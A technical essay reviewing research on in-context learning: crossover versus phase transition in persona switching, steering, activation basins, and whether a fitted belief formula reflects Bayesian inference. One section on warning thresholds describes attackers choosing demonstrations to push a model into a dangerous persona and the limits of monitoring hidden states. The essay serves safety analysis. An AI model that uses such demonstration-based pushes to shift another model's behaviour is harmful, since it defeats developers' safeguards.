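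No finite system can have such a point, because a sum of finitely many smooth functions is smooth. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) calls this the extended singularity theorem, and *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) likewise restricts phase transitions to the limit of infinitely many variables. A kettle holds a finite number of molecules, but so many that nobody could detect the rounding of the jump. In a small system the rounding is visible, and *Phase Transition in Small System* describes the resulting smooth change as a crossover. Because a crossover can be very steep, the way to tell whether it approximates a phase transition is to make the system larger and see whether the change narrows toward zero width.

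The belief-dynamics model has only a crossover, not a phase transition. Its version of the sum has two terms, one for the concept and one for its complement, and belief is a smooth function of m and of any positive N. Belief moves in steps because N is a whole number, but in the worked curve (b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5) no single demonstration adds more than 3.4 percentage points.

The formula does have a limit in which the change becomes a jump. If a·m + b is negative and B is its absolute value, the log-odds are

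log-odds = B·[(N/N\*)^(1−α) − 1]

where N\* is the threshold. As B grows, belief plotted against N/N\* approaches a step from 0 to 1 at N/N\* = 1. B therefore plays the part of the number of particles, and a true phase transition would require an infinitely improbable concept. In the worked example, B is 4.

Dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token, are smooth in m, as the formula is. Jones (2026) points out in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* that their operations are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the persona experiments are dense, so apart from numerical rounding, their answer probabilities can't jump as m changes. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few selected subnetworks, the probabilities can jump where the selection changes.

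Exact transition points do appear when a model's output is fed back to it as input without end. Jones gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a fixed prompt and one further input, the average of all token embeddings weighted by the model's own next-token probabilities. At each step, the model's new probabilities determined the next average. Depending on the temperature and the steering magnitude, the loop settled into repeating text or became chaotic, and some repeating cycles vanished at exact parameter values. Such exact transitions are possible because the loop can repeat without limit, which provides the infinite limit that a finite network lacks. The persona experiments measure a single answer with no such loop, and ordinary text generation differs from both because its context grows.

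### How steep the change is

The steepness at the threshold follows from the formula in two steps. Differentiating the log-odds with respect to ln N gives (1 − α)·γN^(1−α). At the threshold, γN^(1−α) equals |a·m + b|, and the logistic function has a slope of 1/4, so

rise in belief per unit of ln N = (1 − α)·|a·m + b|/4

In the worked example this is 0.5 × 4/4 = 0.5. Doubling the number of demonstrations from about 11 to 23, for instance, raises belief from 35% to 68%. More improbable concepts switch more sharply on a logarithmic axis, but not on an ordinary one, as the table shows for γ = 1 and α = 0.5:

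| a·m + b | Belief reaches 10% | 50% | 90% | Rise per unit of ln N | Rise per demonstration at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | N = 3 | N = 16 | N = 38 | 0.5 | 3.1 points |
| −8 | N = 34 | N = 64 | N = 104 | 1.0 | 1.6 points |
| −16 | N = 191 | N = 256 | N = 331 | 2.0 | 0.8 points |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of additional demonstrations needed to go from 10% to 90% grows from 35 to 140, while the ratio of the total count at 90% to the total count at 10% falls from about 12 to less than 2. The middle row also describes the original concept under steering with a = 2 and m = −2. A vector that suppresses a persona therefore makes the switch look more abrupt on a logarithmic plot, even though each demonstration near the threshold has a smaller effect.

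How sudden the change looks depends on how closely the measurements are spaced. In the worked example, belief is 5% after 1 demonstration, 30% after 10 and 99.8% after 100, which looks like a leap, but adding demonstrations one at a time shows a slow climb. Steering isn't especially abrupt either. At the threshold, belief rises by a/4 per unit of m. With a = 2, the change from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units, over a third of the range from −3 to 3 in which steering the dark personas works.

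A real jump can still come from how a program chooses the answer. If it always takes the more probable token, the output flips from No to Yes when the probability of Yes passes one half, even if that probability only rises from 49% to 51%. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this by measuring the probabilities themselves.

### Averages and single contexts

The steepness formula describes one curve, but the researchers fit theirs to averages over 100 sequences of demonstrations. Suppose that half of the contexts have b = −2 and the other half b = −6, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5 as before:

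| N | Contexts with b = −2 | Contexts with b = −6 | Average of the two | All contexts with b = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The average reaches 50% at 16 demonstrations, although half of the contexts switch at 4 and the other half at 36. The average also rises more slowly, from 10% at less than one demonstration to 90% at about 55, compared with 10% at 3 and 90% at 38 when every context is alike.

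Abrupt switches at different thresholds are one possible source of the discount, and their average can exactly match the curve in the worked example. This happens if the share of contexts that have switched from 0 to 1 by N demonstrations is σ(−4 + √N).

The 100 individual probabilities at the average threshold could distinguish these cases. They would cluster around one half if every context changed gradually, and around 0 and 1 if each one jumped. But each sequence has a random target question, so differences between questions would also spread out the values. A cleaner test would ask the model many questions with the same context, then lengthen the context. Yan and colleagues tracked internal beliefs, measured as persona weights, in individual sequences as well as on average. The weights in individual sequences also moved toward the right persona, though the blend of persona vectors explained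 at most 85% of the variance in a single sequence.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a split of this kind in generated text. A judge scored responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers looked for the steering strength at which the average first attempt scored 30. Few responses scored near 30, because most either stayed on topic or derailed completely. This split doesn't prove that the model's probabilities had jumped, because even an intermediate probability at the start can produce two distinct groups of responses. Once a response starts in one direction, the words already written make it likely to continue that way.

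### Coin flips and repeating patterns

In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), two years before the belief-dynamics paper, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues argued that averages hid abrupt changes. They gave GPT-3.5 models lists of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. In one task, the model judged whether the list came from a random process. In another, it continued the list, and the researchers added up the probabilities of all continuations that fit the pattern. Each pattern gives only one list of a given length, so each curve follows a single context as it grows.

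For all nine patterns in the judgment task, GPT-3.5 was at first confident that the list was random, then quickly became confident that it wasn't. The number of flips before this change differed between patterns, so averaging the nine curves would have made the change look more gradual. In the continuation task, one GPT-3.5 version switched from seemingly random flips to near-perfect repetition. An older version changed more smoothly on longer patterns and never became certain.

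The 2023 paper interprets the sharp changes as model selection, in which the network uses only the most probable hypothesis and switches when another becomes more probable. Averaging over hypotheses, as in the mixture formula, should usually change more gradually, though it can also be quick when the evidence is strong. Each flip that matches a repeating pattern has probability one under the pattern hypothesis and one half under the fair-coin hypothesis, so it doubles the odds of the pattern. The probability of the pattern therefore rises from 10% to 90% in six or seven matching flips, however low it started. Selection would produce a jump between one sequence length and the next, while an S-shaped curve several flips wide is compatible with averaging.

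The continuation measure can also exaggerate the sharpness. It covers six flips at once, so raising the probability of predicting each flip correctly from 0.8 to 0.98 raises the probability of predicting all six correctly from 0.26 to 0.89. These experiments therefore show rapid change in single contexts but don't show a discontinuity. The belief-dynamics model later used averaging.

### Representations that reorganize

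Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, looked for a change inside the network. They placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, took a random walk from neighbor to neighbor, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited. The model had to predict a word next to the current one on the grid. For each word, they averaged the hidden states over the last 50 tokens. They then calculated the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of squared distances between the averages for neighboring words. Low energy means neighbors on the grid are also close together in the model.

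As the walk grew longer, the energy fell and a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states came to resemble the grid. On a logarithmic axis, accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. In a fit with two straight lines, the context length at the break between these phases grew with grid size as a power law. Park and colleagues compare the break to a second-order phase transition and suggest percolation as an explanation. In percolation, a network gradually gains links until most of it suddenly becomes connected.

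Fitting two straight lines will produce a break even if the curve is smooth. In the worked example, belief rises 22 times as fast per unit of ln N at 16 demonstrations as at one, with no kink between them. The break comes later on larger grids, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the model has more to learn on a larger grid. Percolation would also require the bend to become sharper as the grid grows. Park and colleagues call the analogy loose, because their graphs are small and a proper test would need sizes that differ at least a hundredfold. One of their captions describes the model as developing its representation "continuously".

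The old and new structures can also coexist, which doesn't look like one phase replacing another. When the days of the week were linked in a scrambled order, the usual weekly circle remained in the two strongest components of the hidden states and the scrambled one appeared in the next two. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on two graphs and found both layouts in the hidden states at once.

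The reorganization may not cause the rise in accuracy either. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, on ICLR Blogposts, attributes the accuracy to attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Disabling the 32 heads most involved in this copying lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, while disabling 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. Adding the average of the neighbors' vectors to each word's vector was also enough to turn random vectors into a grid. The post doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many tokens, and the simple recall curves that Park and colleagues tried didn't match the observed accuracy.

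### Activation basins

The most direct evidence for sharp boundaries comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved a hidden state along a circle, which keeps its length constant, passed every point through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. The layers pull nearby states together where the output moves slowly, in regions the researchers call basins, and push them apart where it moves fast, which creates barriers.

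Hidden states from two pieces of real text usually lay in separate basins with a barrier between them, while artificial states with similar statistics tended to share a basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Llama 3 8B Instruct had one basin for compliant responses and another for refusals along the steering direction for refusal. Finlayson and colleagues asked it why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the later tokens fell into that basin without further steering. Steering the first token can thus change a whole response, which could help explain why steered responses split into two groups.

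The researchers also used the basins to choose a steering strength. When steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, they adjusted the strength for each token so that the hidden state landed at the bottom of the next basin. On web text unlike the text used for tuning, 6.6% of tokens were non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% with the best fixed strength.

A barrier is a steep region, not a discontinuity. The method measures a derivative and assumes that it is smooth, so it couldn't establish a true jump. Still, basins could conflict with the belief-dynamics model, in which each unit of m adds the same amount to the log-odds. If hidden states hardly respond until they reach a barrier and then cross it quickly, the log-odds in a single context should be flat, then steep, then flat again. Averaging over contexts with barriers at different magnitudes could blur these steps into a nearly straight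 line. Speed between layers isn't the same as log-odds, though, so testing this would require plotting the log-odds of single contexts against finely spaced values of m.

### What a threshold can warn of

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that predicting transition points may become essential for controlling models safely. Their cross-validation supports estimates of the average threshold at steering magnitudes close to those already measured. It didn't test whether the first few demonstrations reveal when a switch will come later, and the formula suggests that this is hard. The three curves below all start at log-odds of −4 and pass through −2 at four demonstrations:

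| α | γ | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 5.9% | 11.9% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 7.0% | 11.9% | 16 |
| 0.7 | 1.32 | 1.8% | 6.4% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 40 |

Up to the fourth demonstration, the curves differ by at most three percentage points, yet the longest threshold is almost four times the shortest. Predicting the shift early therefore requires very precise measurements or a value of α known from similar personas.

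The threshold is also the wrong alarm level for a dangerous behavior, because at that point the model already shows it half the time. For a tolerated probability p, the relevant number of demonstrations is

N(p) = [(log(p/(1 − p)) − a·m − b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With a·m + b = −8, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability reaches 1% at about 12 demonstrations and 5% at about 26, well below the threshold of 64. Differences between contexts reduce the margin further. In the example with two kinds of context, the average threshold is 16, but with a limit of 10 demonstrations the belief would still reach 76% in half of the contexts, and an attacker who can choose the demonstrations will look for those contexts.

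Measurements inside the network might give an earlier signal. In the grid experiment, the Dirichlet energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. But an internal change doesn't always lead to a change in behavior. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found the same reorganization in four other models. These models reliably predicted a valid next word when the walk was part of their own response, but struggled when it was in the user's message, even though the internal grid was at least as accurate there. Monitoring only the hidden states would therefore have detected a shift in both cases.

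If the change is a smooth crossover, watching the log-odds gives earlier warning than watching the behavior. In the example that starts at −8, the first 16 demonstrations move the log-odds halfway to the threshold, but the probability rises only from 0.03% to 1.8%. An observer who counts sampled answers would need hundreds of them to detect that rise, while one with access to the token probabilities could see a change after the first demonstration. Both would need to know in advance which behavior to measure.

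## Whether a good fit shows Bayesian inference

The belief-dynamics model predicts held-out answers well, and its terms are named after parts of Bayes' rule. Concluding that a language model performs Bayesian inference requires three further premises: that Bayes' rule implies the model's formula, that no other process would produce that formula, and that matching behavior shows which computation produced it. The first premise is only partly true, the second is false as stated, and the third depends on what "performs" means.

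### How much of the formula comes from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule explains one feature of the formula, the addition of a prior term and an evidence term. The term a·m comes from the assumption that the network computes belief as a weighted sum of its activations, and the exponent 1 − α comes from previously observed learning curves. Without this exponent's discount, the prediction fails badly, because an exact two-concept learner would adopt a persona after one or two demonstrations.

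For any learning curve of an unsteered model, we can call the log-odds at N = 0 the prior and the change from there to N the log Bayes factor, and the two add up to the observed log-odds by definition. A curve that rose and then fell would fit too, with some demonstrations counting as evidence against the concept they illustrate. The Bayesian reading rules something out only when an independent measurement fixes the value of the prior or of the evidence.

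The second premise fails because the formula is also a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For a fixed α, its inputs are m and N^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues estimated the constants by minimizing cross-entropy, the usual way to fit a logistic regression.

A simple copying mechanism would produce the same equation without comparing how well two hypotheses predict the demonstrations. Suppose some attention heads attend to earlier answers that fit the persona and strengthen the matching answer a little for each one, with diminishing returns, so that N demonstrations add γN^(1−α) to the difference between the two answers' logits. A steering vector adds a·m to that difference, and the network's default preference adds b. Applying softmax then gives exactly the belief-dynamics model.

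The Bayesian reading implies that steering changes the prior but not the weight of the evidence.

### Parallel lines

If that is right, plotting the log-odds against N^(1−α) should give parallel straight lines, one for each steering magnitude m, with slope γ and intercept b + a·m. If steering changed the weight of the evidence, the slope would depend on m.

Bigelow and colleagues plot learning curves for many magnitudes as probabilities, which bunch together near 0 and 1 and hide differences in slope. Neither the March 2026 version of the paper nor the ICML abstract reports a comparison with a formula that lets the slope vary with m.

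Anyone who runs this comparison has to watch the averaging. The published fits use probabilities averaged over 100 prompts. Suppose that half of the prompts start at log-odds of −2 and half at −6, that γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and that a vector adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of every prompt. An experimenter who averages the probabilities first and converts the result to log-odds gets this:

| Demonstrations | Shift in every prompt | Apparent shift from averaged probabilities |
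|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The lines would look uneven even though the effects add perfectly. Averaging the log-odds of individual prompts avoids this problem, and those log-odds can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. α should also be estimated from the unsteered curve alone, because a joint fit can produce an α that makes diverging lines look more parallel.

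Parallel lines would justify calling a·m a change of prior rather than a change in how the model weighs evidence, but the copying network also produces parallel lines, so they would not distinguish it from Bayesian inference. To distinguish the two, researchers need problems in which Bayes' rule fixes the size of each update in advance.

### Problems with a known answer

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used coin flips to test the martingale property, which says that a forecast should not change on average when the forecaster imagines more data. Suppose a coin has landed heads 30 times in 50 flips, and every bias was equally probable at first. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is then 31/52, or 59.6%. After one more flip, it would be 60.4% if the flip were heads and 58.5% if it were tails. The average of these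 two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still 59.6%. A model violates the property if its forecast drifts from this value on average as it reads its own simulated flips, because those flips add no information about the coin.

Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Over 25 generated flips, the results mostly stayed within the range expected of an exact Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but deviations were more common over 100. With samples from a normal distribution, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from the Bayesian predictor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a version of the test written in plain language about patients' symptoms and diseases. The researchers concluded that the results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

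The result is somewhat narrower than that. De Finetti proved that a predictor treats the order of observations as irrelevant exactly when it behaves like a Bayesian who believes that each observation is an independent draw given some unknown parameter. Such a predictor must satisfy the martingale property. But a Bayesian who suspects that the coin changes over time would also fail the test, and language models are trained on many texts in which order matters. The failure therefore counts against a belief in one fixed concept, which the persona formula assumes. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) also points out that a network built to ignore the order of its context can still violate the martingale property.

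Gupta and colleagues reached a conclusion more favorable to the Bayesian account a year later, partly because they allowed for forgetting. All of their models were initially biased toward heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias, so the statement barely affected their predictions, although a Bayesian would treat it as decisive. To study updating, the researchers used a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. They fitted a filter that multiplies its counts of heads and tails by a retention factor before adding each new flip. A factor of 1 would give standard Bayesian updating.

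The fitted factors ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Gupta and colleagues call this a slight discount, but that describes only the upper end. The total weight of remembered flips settles at 1/(1 − factor), which is about 8.4 flips for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9 for the instruction-tuned version that Bigelow and colleagues used. Some forgetting is sensible when a coin changes halfway, so a factor below 1 doesn't refute Bayesian updating. But when researchers can fit the prior and the rate of forgetting separately for each model, they can call a wide range of behavior Bayesian. Gupta and colleagues say they are not claiming that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

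More recent tests leave less room for such adjustments. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 coin flips one at a time. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the coins more clearly. But small models often updated too little, staying too close to 50%, while large ones frequently went much too far toward 0 or 100%. Small models also gave visibly different results when they received the same flips in a single message.

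Samanta and colleagues also tested the link between belief and answer. The models had to infer which of four types a film viewer belonged to from up to 50 ratings, then predict the viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but did not reliably make better predictions. Some gap from the Bayesian benchmark was inevitable because the models were given only the average ratings for each type, while the benchmark used the full distributions. Still, the mixture formula requires that a better belief about the concept carry over to the answer, and in the persona experiments the belief is inferred from the answer alone.

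*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. If a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, someone can sell it a bet on each and profit whatever happens. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, they could construct bets that guaranteed the model a loss in more than half of the scenarios, for almost every model and rule of probability. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. A belief measured with many separate prompts, as in the persona experiments, may therefore not be a single quantity.

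The paper also tests whether models are consistent with their own probabilities, which requires no outside standard. In a game of 20 Questions about animals, the researchers combined the probabilities a model gave to each answer and compared the result with the belief it reported. The two diverged after a few questions without reasoning, but the best open model stayed mostly consistent for ten questions with it. On invented protein-classification problems with an exact solution, reasoning models came close to the correct posterior and wrote out the likelihoods and Bayes' rule correctly in their working.

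In that case one can read the inference in the text, so the system does perform Bayesian inference. This doesn't show that a single pass through the network does the same. The persona experiments measure the probability of the next token, with no room for written reasoning, and the models failed in this condition.

### Order and asymmetry

A formula based on N, the number of demonstrations, assumes that their order has no effect on average, but order can matter in individual prompts. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list whose other items were neutral. In four of the model versions tested, including Qwen3 with and without reasoning, the evidence moved the stated belief further when it came first. The coin-flip filter instead implies that the latest evidence counts most, so no single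 rule for discounting evidence seems to cover both tasks.

*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for estimating an unknown function. Changing the order of the observations could change the language model's final estimate, but never the Gaussian process's. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models were more likely to keep their initial belief when supportive documents came before opposing ones. Paraphrases of one document also persuaded models almost as much as distinct documents did. A good reasoner would discount such repetition, so the discount in persona experiments is less likely to reflect a sensible allowance for redundant demonstrations.

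Evidence for and against a belief may also carry unequal weight. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) tested language models on three choice tasks adapted from psychology. The models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from worse ones. This effect reversed for options the model had not chosen, and disappeared when the prompt did not present the model as making the choices. The researchers also trained idealized agents on such tasks, and these behaved similarly, so the asymmetry may be a good strategy for a learner that chooses its own data. The persona formula does not include this asymmetry, since a model reading demonstrations makes no choices.

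*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that language models updated in a roughly Bayesian way overall, with stronger evidence producing larger changes. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, the models' estimated probability of conviction fell sharply, even when the prompt told them to update as a Bayesian would. The paper interprets this as a bias toward early evidence. But if the weak evidence still pointed toward guilt, the drop looks more like averaging, because further evidence of guilt, however weak, should never lower a Bayesian's estimate.

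### Demonstrations that disagree

The uniform prompts in the persona experiments obscure most of the differences above, because reordering identical labels changes little and the labels never conflict. Prompts that mix answers matching the persona with answers contradicting it would show more of these differences. If M of the N answers contradict the persona, the mismatch count described earlier, with the discount included, gives a log Bayes factor of γ(N − 2M)·N^(−α), which has no new constants to fit.

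If one answer in three contradicts the persona in the usual worked example (b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5), the evidence is a third as large at every prompt length, and the threshold rises from 16 demonstrations to 144. At 576 demonstrations, the model should give the persona's answer 98% of the time. A model that matched frequencies and a Bayesian who considered personas of every degree of consistency would both level off at 67%. This experiment therefore tests the two-concept assumption more directly than it tests Bayes' rule.

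A single contradiction is enough to separate counting from fading memory. The table compares the worked example with the coin-flip filter at a retention factor of 0.47, the value for the instruction-tuned Llama:

| Prompt with 64 demonstrations | Belief-dynamics model | Fading memory |
|---|---|---|
| All fit the persona | 98% | Almost 100% |
| The first contradicts it | 98% | Almost 100% |
| The last contradicts it | 98% | 47% |

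The filter came from work on coin flips and may not describe personas. But with uniform labels, both rules predict a rise to near certainty, so the plateau can't be used to tell them apart.

Steering makes it easy to test for asymmetry, because an experimenter can choose the magnitude at which the two answers are equally probable before any demonstrations (m = 2 in the example with a = 2). One demonstration of the persona should then raise the probability to 73%, and one demonstration of its opposite should lower it to 27%. If one of these changes were consistently larger than the other, the weight of evidence would depend on its direction.

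Researchers could also set the prior themselves. Arora and colleagues recovered roughly equal priors from small networks trained on five equally common sources. A stronger test would train one network on data where a concept appears in a tenth of the documents and another on data where it appears in a hundredth. The prior log-odds would be −2.2 and −4.6, so with γ = 1 and α = 0.5 the thresholds should be about 5 and 21 demonstrations. If the updating is Bayesian, the gap of 2.4 in log-odds should persist at every prompt length, with a, γ and α unchanged. A match at N = 0 alone would show only that the networks had learned the base rates.

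### The case for calling it Bayesian anyway

Defenders of the Bayesian account can accept nearly all of these findings. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) grant that language models violate the symmetries of exact Bayesian inference, and argue that the useful question is how much the violations worsen the models' predictions. They measure this in bits, as a model's extra prediction loss compared with an exact Bayesian predictor.

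For evidence with no natural order, they prove that this loss has two parts. The first is the loss that remains after averaging the model's predictions over all orderings. The second, which is never negative, is the extra loss from using only one ordering. Suppose the Bayesian probability is 70% and the model gives 60% in one order and 80% in the other. The average prediction is exactly 70%, so the first part is zero, and the second part averages only 0.036 bits.

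On sequences of 256 binary symbols, the penalty for inaccurate probabilities was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. The researchers had mixed 1% of a uniform guess into the predictions to avoid infinite penalties. Both figures are small, but a small penalty in bits can correspond to a sizable error in probability. The smaller model's probabilities were off by about four percentage points on average, while a Bayesian who had seen 256 symbols would be uncertain about the true frequency by only about three.

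Chlon and colleagues then compared the models' predictions with a non-Bayesian alternative, which uses the observed frequency of each symbol as its probability. The models were closer to the Bayesian predictions, especially after only a few symbols, when raw frequencies give zero probability to any symbol not yet seen. Adding one to every count removed most of the difference, because this is the counting rule from the dice example, which gives an exact Bayesian prediction. No behavioral test can therefore distinguish a network that counts and adds one from one that infers the bias of the coin.

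In another experiment, copying the small part of the hidden state that encoded the symbol counts from one prompt into another moved the second prompt's prediction 88% of the way toward the first's. Copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The order effects came largely from the signals that encode each token's position. Restarting the position numbers at each demonstration made predictions vary 21 times less across orderings, but also made them slightly worse. Small transformers trained without position signals showed no order effects. These results support the view that the networks summarize the data much as a Bayesian would, with an added sensitivity to order.

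The size of that addition varies by task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, averaging over 16 orderings of the demonstrations barely improved the predictions. With collections of evidence documents, averaging improved Qwen2.5-7B's predictions by about 0.10 nats per token, ten times as much as it improved Llama-3.1-8B's.

The persona experiments already average over random sequences of demonstrations, so this defense applies directly to them. It also supports Bigelow and colleagues' comparison with human judgment. But a developer can't infer from a near-optimal average how a model will respond to one particular prompt.

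A second way to defend the belief account is to treat it as a description only of what a model computes and why. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr separated that question about an information-processing system from the questions of what procedure the system uses and what physical parts carry out the procedure. For example, "it multiplies" correctly answers the first question for two calculators that return the same products, even if one adds logarithms and the other shifts binary digits. Bigelow and colleagues, who cite Marr, go further and say that belief updating explains both a model's behavior and the effects of changing its internal representations. But they leave open whether the network's procedure resembles any known algorithm for inference, such as drawing random samples, and in which layers it weighs the evidence.

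On this reading, the copying network is compatible with Bayesian inference. If it combines a default preference with accumulated support as Bayes' rule prescribes, it is one way of carrying out the update, just as counting heads and tails and adding one to each count is a way of inferring a coin's bias. For a few small transformers, there is better evidence than behavior, because internal weights track exact posteriors and later layers use them. It is unknown whether the same holds for personas in a large model.

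This reply saves the account but weakens it as an explanation. An explanation of what a system computes is convincing because the behavior matches the best solution to a problem, and the discount is where the behavior departs from that solution. Someone who adjusts the Bayesian standard until it fits has described the behavior without explaining why it takes that form. The reply also defends less than Bigelow and colleagues claim. They end their paper by claiming to reveal "a common Bayesian mechanism", but their experiments support only a common formula.

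A developer can use the formula's four constants, fitted to earlier measurements, to estimate how far a vector shifts the threshold, and the estimate is equally good whether the network performs Bayesian inference or merely adds two influences. The distinction matters when someone applies the constants to conditions that nobody has measured. For example, treating γ as a weight of evidence gives some basis for predicting the effect of contradictory demonstrations, which treating it as a regression coefficient does not.

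### Steering as a change of weights

Xu and colleagues describe steering without any reference to belief. Much of a transformer consists of steps that multiply a hidden state h by a matrix of weights W and add a fixed vector c, called the bias. Adding a steering vector has the same effect as changing c. Fine-tuning changes W as well, and so does LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that restricts the change to a simple form. All three methods fit one expression:

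new output = (W + m·ΔW)·h + (c + m·Δc)

Steering doesn't change the model's weights (ΔW = 0). This follows from the algebra of the operation, and a defender of the belief account can accept it. The algebraic description and the belief account differ in what they predict about behavior.

They differ first in what they measure. Xu and colleagues separate a model's *preference* between two matched answers from its *utility*, the total probability of giving either answer, which they use as a measure of its ability to respond sensibly. If steering only moved belief from one persona to another, and both personas answered Yes or No, the combined probability of Yes and No would stay close to one. Xu and colleagues found that utility generally peaked near m = 0 and declined on both sides, which they attribute to the validity decay described earlier. A model based only on the odds between two answers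 can't represent this loss.

Fine-tuning provides a sharper contrast. The persona selection model treats it as an update of the weights on different characters, so in the simplest case it should shift b and leave the effect of demonstrations alone. In the expression above, however, the change that fine-tuning makes to the output is m·(ΔW·h + Δc), which depends on the hidden state, and demonstrations alter the hidden state. Suppose that N demonstrations move h by an amount E along a direction d, and that the network reads log-odds from the output with weights w. The change in log-odds is then

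m·w·(ΔW·h₀ + Δc) + m·E·w·(ΔW·d)

where h₀ is the hidden state without demonstrations. The second part contains both m and E, so the effect of fine-tuning would grow or shrink as the prompt gets longer. It disappears for a steering vector, where ΔW is zero.

The parallel-lines test can therefore also compare the two descriptions. An experimenter would scale a LoRA update by m, as Xu and colleagues did, but would also vary the number of demonstrations, which they did not. Parallel lines for both methods would favor the view that each one changes a prior. Parallel lines for steering but diverging lines for LoRA would match the prediction of the weight-change description, but not that of the belief account in its simplest form. Nonlinear later layers could obscure this difference, so the experiment would be most informative at small values of m, where the log-odds respond almost linearly to both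 methods.
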